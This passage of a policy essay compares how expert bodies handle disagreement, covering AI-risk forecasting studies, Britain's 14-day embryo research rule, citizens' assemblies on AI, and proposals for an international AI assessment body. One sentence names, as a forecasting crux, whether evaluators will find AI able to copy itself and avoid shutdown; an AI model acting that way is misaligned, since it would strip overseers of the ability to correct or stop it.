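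This roughly fits the argument about facts and tradeoffs, since people with similar forecasts wanted different policies. But economists may also have opposed the guarantee for factual reasons that the survey didn't measure, such as its effect on private employers. Similar forecasts of two outcomes therefore can't show that the disagreement about policy comes from values.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

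An earlier Forecasting Research Institute project did include discussion. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Participants discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes two groups of 11 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly.

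| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 specialists | 11 specialists |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outthinks people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
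| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The figures in the table are group medians. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, so they disagreed mostly about what would follow. They differed on when AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences came from different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, had often wiped out less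 intelligent ones, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points). Both groups also found it informative to ask whether their peers would change their minds, which suggests that people's views on AI risk come partly from those around them.

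The organisers picked people from the two ends of the debate, so the gap doesn't show how divided AI experts are in general. They found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The lack of movement is more informative, and it also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, about 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent that they had not, and 41 per cent that it was complicated.

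### Forecasts that events have tested

Since the summer of 2025 the institute has put new questions every month or so to a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first full report, covers 339 experts. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The 277 experts who answered the second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers.

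Some of the forecasts can already be compared with what happened. The first row below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the others come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd is a member of the panel.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
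| Share of work done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by October 2026 | No (most forecasters) | No |

Forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected AI to score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

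Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that respondents to a 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that 169 people had answered in that tournament, and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Forecasts for a single year can be much better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents to another survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7, though their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

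Together, these results support the economists who expect AI to become capable quickly but change the economy slowly. They don't yet show that the economic effects will stay small, because large effects that take a long time to arrive would at first look the same as small ones.

Experts do respond to such events. Panellists rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rate 7 and electricity rates 8. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months, whereas eight weeks of debate in 2023 had barely changed the sceptics' views.

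### How much weight the numbers can bear

The experts who respond may not be representative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147, about 3 per cent, finished the survey. Only two of the economists in the final sample came from the group of prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but could not adjust for whatever makes someone willing to spend eight hours on questions about AI. Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock also worked on both the economic survey and the adversarial collaboration, and Open Philanthropy funded both, so other teams should repeat this work before governments rely on it heavily.

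Rare events are harder to forecast well, and forecasts of them are much harder to check. The panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10 per cent of humanity by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so there is no record against which to check these forecasts. Even a record covering many rare events may be of little help. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1 per cent chance, and another gives each a 1 per cent chance. Even if the second is right, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the disasters will happen, and in that case the record would be only weak evidence about which forecaster was right.

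AI forecasters have the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading AI models gave a median probability of 6 per cent for a similar catastrophe by 2050, compared with the experts' 2 per cent. The models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but treats its skill at conditional questions as an open problem. Conditional forecasts are hard to score, whether people or AI models make them. A government planning for rapid progress most needs forecasts that assume it, but if that progress doesn't arrive by 2030, nobody will learn whether those forecasts were any good.

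Numbers can also look more exact than they are. The institute reported in 2025 that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on an online forum, pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario as the best match in 2030. An expert could answer 23 per cent and still think that the scenario had almost no chance of becoming the majority's choice. The institute corrected its wording.

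*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects more broadly to single-number estimates of AI risk. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three covered ones, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and no single number in that range describes what the observer knows. CSET thinks most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind, and would report both limits. That avoids the false precision of "3.7 per cent", but a range as wide as the die's, 17 to 67 per cent, may be too wide to act on, a difficulty it shares with Betz's hedged statements.

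### Disagreement without a clash of values

The adversarial collaboration is good evidence that experts can disagree about AI without having different values. Much of their disagreement was about facts that nobody can know yet. Presumably nobody in either group wanted humanity to die out, so they were like Pielke's families facing a tornado, except that they had no reliable forecast of its path.

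Inductive risk may still have affected the probabilities, and the institute could not rule out motives unrelated to evidence. But the participants' explanations were mostly about how the world works.

Ministers may be able to agree on a decision even when experts disagree on the facts. The finance and labour ministers in the earlier example would disagree only if a delay spared between about 1.3 and 3.3 million workers. If every expert's range lay below 1.3 million, both ministers would go ahead without a delay, whichever expert was right. But if the experts' ranges covered everything from 1.3 to 3.3 million, each minister could pick the expert whose forecast supported her position, as Sarewitz warned, and publishing the full range of forecasts would make that expert easier to find.

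## Embryo research and citizens' assemblies: bodies that deliberate about values

If the finance and labour ministers disagreed only about values, better forecasts would not help them agree. In 1982 a British committee took on a harder conflict of values, between medical progress and the protection of human embryos. Its members never reached a consensus, but most backed a precise rule that became law in 1990 and still applies.

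### The Warnock Committee

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory. The treatment often produced more embryos than doctors could use, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. No British law regulated this research. In July 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend one.

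The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) presents the conclusions of a 16-member committee that included an embryologist, a neurologist, a theologian, two obstetricians, lawyers and social workers. The committee collected evidence from about 300 organisations and specialists and received 695 letters and submissions from the public.

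The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo and declined to say when it becomes a person. Its members wrote that questions about personhood look factual, but that the answers are "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". All 16 thought an embryo deserved some protection in law, but they disagreed about how much, and some signed formal dissents.

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
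| Give embryos some legal protection | 16 | 0 |
| Allow research on spare embryos from IVF | 13 | 3 |
| Allow research on embryos created for research | 9 | 7 |

The three who opposed all research argued that it is wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They also predicted that "spare" would become a euphemism, because doctors would be tempted to produce more embryos than their patients needed. Four others accepted research on spare embryos but not the creation of embryos that would never have a chance to develop. The remaining nine replied that a spare embryo has no such chance either, and that nobody can study fertilisation without sometimes creating an embryo. Two members also dissented on surrogacy. In all, half the committee signed at least one dissent.

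### Why fourteen days?

The majority wanted a time limit but couldn't derive one from biology. The committee wrote that development is continuous and that no stage matters more than another. Its members still thought they had to make "some precise decision" to calm public anxiety. People who gave evidence had suggested several possible limits.

| Limit, in days after fertilisation | Reason | Supporters |
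|---|---|---|
| About 6 | The embryo starts to implant in the womb | Some groups |
| 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | | British Medical Association |
| 17 | The nervous system starts to develop | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | Before this the embryo cannot feel pain | People who judged research by its benefits and harms |

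Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, credits the committee's embryologist, Anne McLaren, with proposing the primitive streak as the marker. This is a thickening of cells that appears on about the fifteenth day and shows where the body will form. It is also roughly the last point at which one embryo can become identical twins, so someone could argue that no definite individual exists before it. The number itself was not new. An American ethics board had proposed 14 days in 1979, according to *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*

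In 2017, Warnock explained why the committee had counted days instead of naming a stage of development. A scientist accused of breaking a rule about stages could claim that the embryo was growing slowly, and the court would need experts to decide, but "everyone can count up to 14". The law that Parliament eventually passed also mentions the primitive streak. According to the regulator, the HFEA, research must stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever is earlier, so slow growth is still not a defence for continuing past 14 days.

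### Parliament decides

Members of Parliament were at first inclined to ban the research altogether. The first two votes below are from Hansard, the official record of debates. They were on bills that never became law, while the third vote was on the bill that did.

| Vote in the House of Commons | For a ban | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, Enoch Powell's bill | 238 | 66 |
| October 1986, leave to introduce a similar bill | 229 | 129 |
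| April 1990, amendment to the government's bill | 193 | 364 |

The share of members voting for a ban fell from 78 to 35 per cent. The number voting for a ban fell by only 45, while the number voting against rose by 298, so most of the change must have come from people who had not voted in 1985, some of whom had entered Parliament at the 1987 election. The change is therefore not enough to show that the committee's arguments converted Parliament.

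The government took no side in 1990. It drafted two clauses, one allowing embryo research under licence and the other forbidding it, and gave members a free vote. Hansard records that Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, explained the case for each before giving his own opinion. A colleague closed the debate with the Lord Chancellor's view that once people understand the facts, the matter is "entirely for moral judgment". Ministers set out the options and elected politicians chose between them, which is close to the arrangement Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend for climate policy.

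The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in a laboratory beyond the limit. It also created the HFEA, which licenses each research project. Warnock later said, in an interview quoted by BioEdge, that the proposals got through Parliament only because they named a specific number of days.

### One rule, different reasons

Views on embryos range from full moral status at fertilisation to none at all. In between, as *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes, are gradualists, who think an embryo acquires moral status as it develops. The 14-day limit offered each group something:

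- Gradualists could support it because an embryo has little moral status so early.
- People who saw the embryo as a cluster of cells could accept it as the price of public trust. The price was low, because no scientist could then keep an embryo alive for even ten days.
- People who saw the embryo as a person could prefer it to the existing law. Clarke told the Commons that researchers could legally try to clone people or create hybrids of humans and animals.

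A rule can therefore win without being most people's first choice. Suppose 35 of 100 legislators want a ban, 35 want no limit and 30 want a 14-day limit, and both larger groups rank the 14-day limit second. The 14-day limit would beat a ban by 65 votes to 35, and no limit by the same margin, even though 70 of the 100 legislators would have preferred something else.

The committee agreed on a workable rule without resolving its members' differences over values. They never settled how much an embryo is worth compared with a cure for infertility, and agreed only that there must be "some barriers that are not to be crossed". The three dissenters and the 193 MPs who voted for a ban rejected the rule itself, and most of them presumably obeyed the law because they had lost the vote.

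The case still counts against part of the original argument, which attributed experts' agreement on tradeoffs to similar backgrounds, bargaining or vague wording. The committee's members had differing values and professions, yet they produced a precise rule. They did compromise, but openly, and their report shows who disagreed and why. However, they adopted the rule by majority. If the committee had needed unanimity, the three members who opposed all research could have blocked any limit above zero.

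### Is the line arbitrary?

Critics on both sides said that there is no morally important difference between an embryo of 13 days and one of 15. Supporters of research therefore wanted it to continue for as long as was technically possible, while opponents wanted no research at all. Warnock conceded that the criticism was "partly justified", since the committee could have picked a slightly different number of days. She thought that having a fixed limit in law mattered more than the exact number.

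Cavaliere thinks these critics missed the committee's purpose, which was to keep the public's trust in science rather than to find the most consistent moral theory. That purpose explains why the committee had to draw a line somewhere, but not why a person who believes that life begins at fertilisation should respect this one. Cavaliere also calls the committee's approach relativist, which seems too strong, because its members wrote that people in a plural society share some morality and that the law expresses it.

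The biological reason for the 14-day limit has weakened since 1984. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021), in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, point out that most embryos would never split into twins, so in most cases an individual is probably present well before day 14. Conjoined twins may occasionally form as late as day 21, which would support a later limit. According to a rival theory, twinning happens at the first division of the fertilised egg, which would support a much earlier limit. Blackshaw and Rodger still want to keep the 14-day limit, mainly because moving it could damage public trust.

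The dispute extended to terminology. Some scientists began to call the embryo before day 14 a "pre-embryo". Ken Hargreaves, who introduced the 1986 bill, told the Commons that the term made embryos seem less important than they were. Blackshaw and Rodger attribute the idea to the committee, but David Davies, who had sat on it, wrote in 1986 that nobody had put the term before its members. He accused the scientists who used the term of "manipulating words".

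### Pressure to move the limit

The limit stopped hardly any researchers in its first 26 years. In 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, and scientists soon asked for more time. Warnock was persuaded that even two or three extra days could teach them a surprising amount, but she wanted to keep the limit for the time being. She said her caution had "nothing to do with science, and everything to do with politics". Opponents had always said that the limit would move as soon as researchers could reach it, and she did not want to prove them right.

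The HFEA has since recommended 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an influential independent body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. That would let researchers watch the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Anyone wanting to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would enforce it.

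The Nuffield Council also consulted the public, in a dialogue described in Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025). *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026) reports that 110 members of the public took part in the review, which considered options from a total ban to no legal limit. Participants were less willing to support 56 days, when most major organs have begun to form. The Nuffield Council says its safeguards reflect what participants wanted, including a clear limit in law.

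Ben Hurlbut, an American bioethicist, objects that useful results don't justify removing an ethical boundary. For example, doctors may not destroy groups of neurons in a healthy volunteer's brain, even if the volunteer consents and the experiment would certainly teach them something. The limit is still 14 days, and it is unclear whether Parliament will act. If Parliament raises it to 30, the opponents' prediction will have come partly true, though about half a century after the committee began work and only by another vote.

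### Choosing the deliberators by lot

The government picked Warnock's committee, and most of its members were senior professionals. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A typical one works like this:

1. The organisers send invitations to randomly chosen addresses or telephone numbers.
2. They draw a second lot among those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education.
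3. The members hear experts and campaigners with different views, and question them.
4. They talk in small groups, with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating.
5. They draft recommendations and vote on them, and the organisers publish the results.

Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider abortion, which is Pielke's example of a dispute where people share no aim. Ninety-nine citizens and a judge met over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. Of the members who voted, 64 per cent wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In the referendum of May 2018, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban, a result close to the assembly's. A third of voters still disagreed, so, as in Britain, a vote settled what the law would be but not the moral question.

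### Assemblies on AI

Organisers have tried several versions of the method on AI.

| | Belgium, 2024 | Taiwan, 2024 | Meta's Community Forum, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | About 450 | 1,545, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
| Format | Three weekends, in person | Online, in groups of about ten | Online, in small groups |
| Subject | The EU's approach to AI | Fraud and false information online | How AI chatbots should behave |
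| Audience | EU leaders | The government | Meta |

Belgium held its panel while it chaired the meetings of EU governments. The members produced nine messages about how Europe should develop and control AI. The European Parliament had passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in March, before the panel finished, so the citizens could hope to influence only later decisions. Few people object to messages as broad as theirs, such as that AI should serve human needs, while an exact rule like the 14-day limit on embryo research is easier to oppose.

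Taiwan's assembly had a narrower subject and a clearer result. It considered advertisements in which fraudsters used AI to imitate celebrities. The digital ministry recruited participants by texting 200,000 random numbers, and the participants supported making large platforms verify who pays for advertisements. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, later said that over 85 per cent had backed the main measures and the others could live with them. That July, Taiwan's parliament passed a law requiring such checks. The assembly probably helped, but fraud was already a political priority, so the law might have passed anyway. The participants also had less to reconcile than Warnock's committee did, because hardly anyone defends fraud.

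Meta's forum gives the best evidence of how much people change their minds. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the forum with Meta, surveyed participants before and after. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, by roughly 4 to 12 percentage points. These modest changes fit the experience of the Warnock Committee. Its members said their feelings had shifted as they worked, but there were still three dissents at the end.

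### Objections to citizens' assemblies

Meta's example also shows why people worry about who frames the question. A company that asks how its chatbots should behave has already assumed that it will offer them. Organisers also choose the witnesses and the briefing papers, and a slightly more favourable account of AI could explain a rise of 4 points. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting rival groups check the materials. They can also include options they themselves dislike, as the Nuffield review did when it considered a total ban.

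Small assemblies can misrepresent the public by chance. If a country is evenly divided, a random group of 60 has about a 15 per cent chance of containing at least 36 people on the same side. In a group of 450, the chance of a split that lopsided is less than one in 10,000. Assemblies of any size can also be unrepresentative because most people ignore the invitation. Those who accept may be more interested in politics or more trusting of government, and a second random draw that balances age and region will not correct for that. Defenders rightly point out that a parliament or an expert panel is much less representative, but an expert panel does not usually claim to speak for the public.

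Governments can also ignore the recommendations, because most assemblies only advise. That is easy to defend, since voters can neither elect nor remove the members. The Warnock Committee could only advise too. Its limit on embryo research took six years to become law, and the limit's authority now comes from Parliament, while in Ireland the authority came from the referendum.

A global assembly on AI would be even harder to organize. It would need interpreters, reliable ways to select people at random in countries without good population records, and someone with the power to act on the result. Participants from countries that punish dissent might not speak freely. The Warnock Committee considered an international approach to embryo research but decided against one for the time being, because countries had different moral and legal traditions and should form their own views first. More than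 a dozen countries then wrote the 14-day limit into their own laws, although no global body required it.

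## What the cases imply for designing an AI assessment body

Parliament could settle the limit on embryo research by a vote, while the IPCC needs every government's agreement to print a chart. This and other differences between the cases give some guidance on how to build an assessment body for AI.

| Case | Kind of question | Goal agreed? | Who settled the text | Dissent | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
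| IPCC, physical science | Factual | Not needed | Authors and all governments | Caveats, rarely a footnote | Six to seven years | Clear findings that grew stronger |
| IPCC, who should cut or pay | Facts and values | In part | Authors and all governments | Disputed text deleted | Six to seven years | Vague summary, detail left in the chapters |
| Ozone, CFC substitutes | Factual, narrow | Yes, by treaty | Panel members | Minority views included | Reviews at least every four years | Governments mostly followed the advice |
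| Ozone, methyl bromide | Mostly factual | Yes, with an exception | Experts advised, governments decided | Doubtful requests listed separately | Five months | Deadlock, then compromise |
| World agriculture (IAASTD) | Broad, facts and values | Only in general terms | Authors, then governments | Companies resigned | Four years | Three governments did not sign |
| AI Safety Report | Mostly factual | No | Chair | Footnote or appendix | About a year | Tradeoffs named but not weighed |
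| UN panel's first report | Factual, with some advice | No | 40 members | General disclaimer | Four months | Clear on tests, unsure about jobs |
| Expert forecasts | Factual, about the future | Not needed | Nobody | Visible in the spread | Weeks to months | Wide ranges |
| Warnock Committee | Mostly values | No | Majority of 16 | Signed dissents | Two years, then six to become law | A precise rule |
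| Irish citizens' assembly | Mostly values | No | Majority vote | Published votes | Five weekends | A clear recommendation, close to the referendum result |

The two IPCC rows make the cleanest comparison, because the governments and rules were the same and the questions differed. Across the other cases, members agreed most clearly on narrow questions that evidence could answer, such as whether a CFC substitute worked in a particular use. Text tended to become vague or disappear when people who could veto it had conflicting interests. On questions of value, the clear answers came from votes, which left a losing minority.

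There are exceptions. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a factual question, but eight weeks of argument hardly brought the two groups of forecasters closer, because no evidence yet available could show who was right. In 1995 governments argued at length over one adjective in a physical finding. Governments also deadlocked over methyl bromide, despite a treaty deadline and narrow questions. The ten cases differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most, but they do show which arrangements have caused trouble before.

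### Mandate

A broad mandate attracts more countries but is harder to carry out. Many countries worry more about missing AI's benefits than about its dangers, and would lose interest in a report that covered only risks. But each added topic takes time and gives governments something else to argue about. Pouget and Dennis thought no single body could carry out both a broad and a narrow mandate. Insisting on peer-reviewed research also excludes the newest company data.

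They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would write a broad one with governments over several years, as the IPCC does. Independent scientists, hosted permanently by an organization such as the OECD, would write a narrow one every year on the risks of advanced AI. The two teams could share some advisers and staff but would stay separate so that UN negotiations didn't slow the scientists down.

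Governments created only half of this. The Safety Report resembles the narrow assessment, but the UN panel covers a broad subject every year without government approval of its text. Pouget and Dennis had warned that a UN process led by scientists might report less on risks and miss the political benefits of involving governments. The September brief on loss of control suggests that the panel is not avoiding the subject of risks. The political benefits are less evident, but giving governments a bigger role might not have won over the United States, because it objected to any UN involvement in AI governance.

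In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University proposes a narrower mandate than the title suggests. NeurIPS, a research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, would seek agreement only on questions that depend on technical expertise, such as which tests of AI models to trust or whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its danger. It would not address whether regulating AI is a good idea or how much testing companies should have to pay for. This limit largely answers the objection that researchers have no authority over tradeoffs.

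Bommasani would begin with a year-round working group, a special category of papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The surveys seem the most useful of these, because they would show how far the field agrees, whereas the UN panel can report only what 40 people accept. The plan's weakness is that AI companies fund much of the conference and employ many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a rule that stops reviewers from judging a colleague's paper would not help when thousands of voters work for companies that all want lighter regulation.

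NeurIPS could give either of Pouget and Dennis's reports an agreed list of sound tests, but it would be a poor place to assess wages because few AI researchers study them.

Whoever sets an assessment body's mandate also decides which officials will read its reports. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) drew lessons from the climate panel for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections. They point out that the parent organisation determines which government departments take part. If an AI body deals only with digital ministries, a labour minister may never hear about its chapter on jobs.

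### Members and their interests

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sets out the Oxford scheme in detail. No one who works for a government or company, or earns significant consulting fees from one, could sit on the committee that writes the main report, but former employees could. The rule covers salaries and fees but does not mention shares, which could be worth far more to an engineer who has just left an AI company.

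A strict ban on experts with industry ties protects credibility, but it also excludes people who know how the systems work. The ozone panel recruited from industry and relied on members with competing interests to check one another. An AI body could do the same only if it also recruited from firms that buy AI systems or are harmed when those systems fail.

Developers could still give evidence and comment on drafts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written by the organisers of a workshop of 22 experts, adds a rule from auditing that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later check its work. An assessment body could apply this rule to individuals by barring a member who advised a company on its safety tests from taking part in the chapter's assessment of those tests.

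Members also need money to take part. The IPCC has a trust fund that pays for experts and delegates from poorer countries to travel to meetings. Without a similar fund, a body can appoint a balanced group and still hear mostly from people whose universities pay for their travel.

### What governments may do

Hughes and colleagues argue that people who have to act on an assessment should help make it. Taking part in the IPCC makes governments answerable for its findings when they negotiate, but it also brings their politics into the assessment.

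Jackson and colleagues give more weight to that drawback, warning that the IPCC's reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of risk. They think an AI body would face similar pressure because developers and the countries that host them have strong reasons to play down the dangers. They do not claim to know how to protect a body from this pressure without losing the legitimacy that broad participation brings.

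The warning is sound, but removing governments would not solve the whole problem. Climate scientists have also tended to avoid dramatic claims for reasons of their own. Government pressure can also make a report more alarming, since a government that wants to restrict a foreign rival's models would welcome that.

An AI assessment body could reasonably let governments choose its questions and comment on drafts, but not approve the text. Its answers will be more useful if governments say at the start which decisions they face and which options they are considering. But a power to delete sentences at the end would let them hide findings. They could instead publish a signed reply on the same day as the report. Without the power to approve the text, governments would feel less ownership of the findings than they do at the IPCC, and some would ignore them.

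### The decision rule

Morse and colleagues would give governments more power than that, but no single government could veto the text. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, which could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote, or 27 states. Any state that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote.

This rule would probably have saved the IPCC's investment figure in 2022. The United States and China would each have needed 26 allies to remove it, and could otherwise have stated their objections in footnotes. The rule protects findings less well when most governments dislike them. For example, 27 governments might easily vote to remove a conclusion that public subsidies for national AI champions rarely work.

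The council would also have to approve the finished report by a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could block it. They might threaten to do so to bargain over a sentence they lacked the votes to change. It would be safer to publish the experts' text automatically and let the council vote only on amendments.

Morse and colleagues want the experts to decide on the annual report by consensus and on the reports of smaller working groups by a two-thirds vote. To make consensus easier to reach, they would have the experts include all "credible positions" on an issue. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide which positions are credible, and a chair who dislikes a view can call it fringe.

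An AI assessment body could set different rules for agreement on different kinds of statements. It could require nearly all members to accept anything it calls an established finding, and describe everything else as disputed. For probabilities, it could publish the spread of members' estimates without requiring agreement. For a comparison of policy options, members would have to agree only that the description of each option was fair. They would not vote on which option was best, because a change in membership could reverse the result without any new evidence.

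### Showing dissent

Pouget and Dennis recount that in a short dissent in the interim Safety Report of 2024, Ireland's representative "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative". Readers could not tell which findings Ireland would have changed, so they could do little with the objection.

A more useful dissent would identify the sentence it disputes, propose alternative wording and cite evidence for the change. The body would then report how many members supported the dissent. A minister would learn more from reading that 37 members accepted a finding and three dissented because they distrusted one survey than from reading that "experts disagree".

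Printing dissents has drawbacks. Lobbyists will quote the three dissenters and ignore the 37 who agreed, and members may start to object to get attention. The Oxford scheme addresses this by letting its advisory councils for industry and civil society each add a footnote only if their members are unanimous. But then a single company could block an objection that every other firm supported. Requiring evidence for each dissent would discourage frivolous ones without giving anyone a veto over other people's objections.

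Experts who disagree about the size of a danger may still agree about what would reduce it. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models of the same risk for this reason. One model might estimate the yearly damage from AI-assisted hacking at $2 billion and another at $20 billion, yet in both, faster security updates might reduce the damage more than limits on releasing AI models. A body that published only the damage estimates would leave out the agreement that mattered most to a minister choosing between the two measures.

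### How often to report

Regular reports let readers compare one year with the next. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* suggests that it would be hard to tell whether AI policies were working without such a comparison. Each report has to use the same questions and measures for the comparison to work, and the Safety Report stopped doing this when it changed its scope in 2026.

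Participants in the workshop on risk models preferred updates prompted by events, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack. A fixed schedule can leave a finding out of date for months, or make experts revise a chapter when nothing has changed. An assessment body can combine the two approaches by answering a short set of standing questions every year and doing quick reviews in between. If only the chair or the sponsoring government can call a review, awkward events may go unreviewed, so a small group of members, perhaps five, should also be able to demand one.

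### A two-week review in cryptography

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) showed in November 2026 that a narrow review can be quick. CIRG lists 21 members, all cryptographers serving in a personal capacity. On 16 November Anthropic sent several of them mathematical results about lattice cryptography, which several new US standards rely on to resist future quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out two weeks later.

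The main result was a new quantum attack on some of these problems. Its running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each component of the lattice. This is much slower than exponential growth. Ignoring constants, if n rises from 256 to 65,536, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2²⁵⁶, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

The attack does not break the standards, though a reader could easily conclude that it does. Its constants are enormous, and the standards become stronger by adding components while n stays at 256. CIRG found that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what it needs against the smallest versions of the standards. The members also expected others to improve the attack soon, and said that the important question was whether those improvements would reduce the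 computation needed to break the standards.

The reviewers could work fast because they had one mathematical question, the right specialists and no governments to satisfy. A similar review of AI and wages would take much longer, since no proof can settle the question.

As well as reporting facts, the group recommended continuing the move to the new standards. It also made a judgement about a tradeoff, urging standards agencies to approve a wider choice of systems "even at some cost in efficiency". This caused little controversy, probably because nearly everyone wants secure communications, just as everyone in Pielke's tornado example wants to stay safe.

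They also had to rely on Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Outsiders can't check a failed search the way they can check a proof, because they need to know what the searchers tried and for how long. The group asked AI companies to publish that information.

The cryptographers' review group needs better procedures. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group and said it was independent of the company. The group's website didn't explain how it would choose cases or publish findings. Its assessment was issued in the group's name, without the number of members who approved it. These gaps did little harm because other mathematicians could check the results, but they would matter more if the evidence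 were secret.

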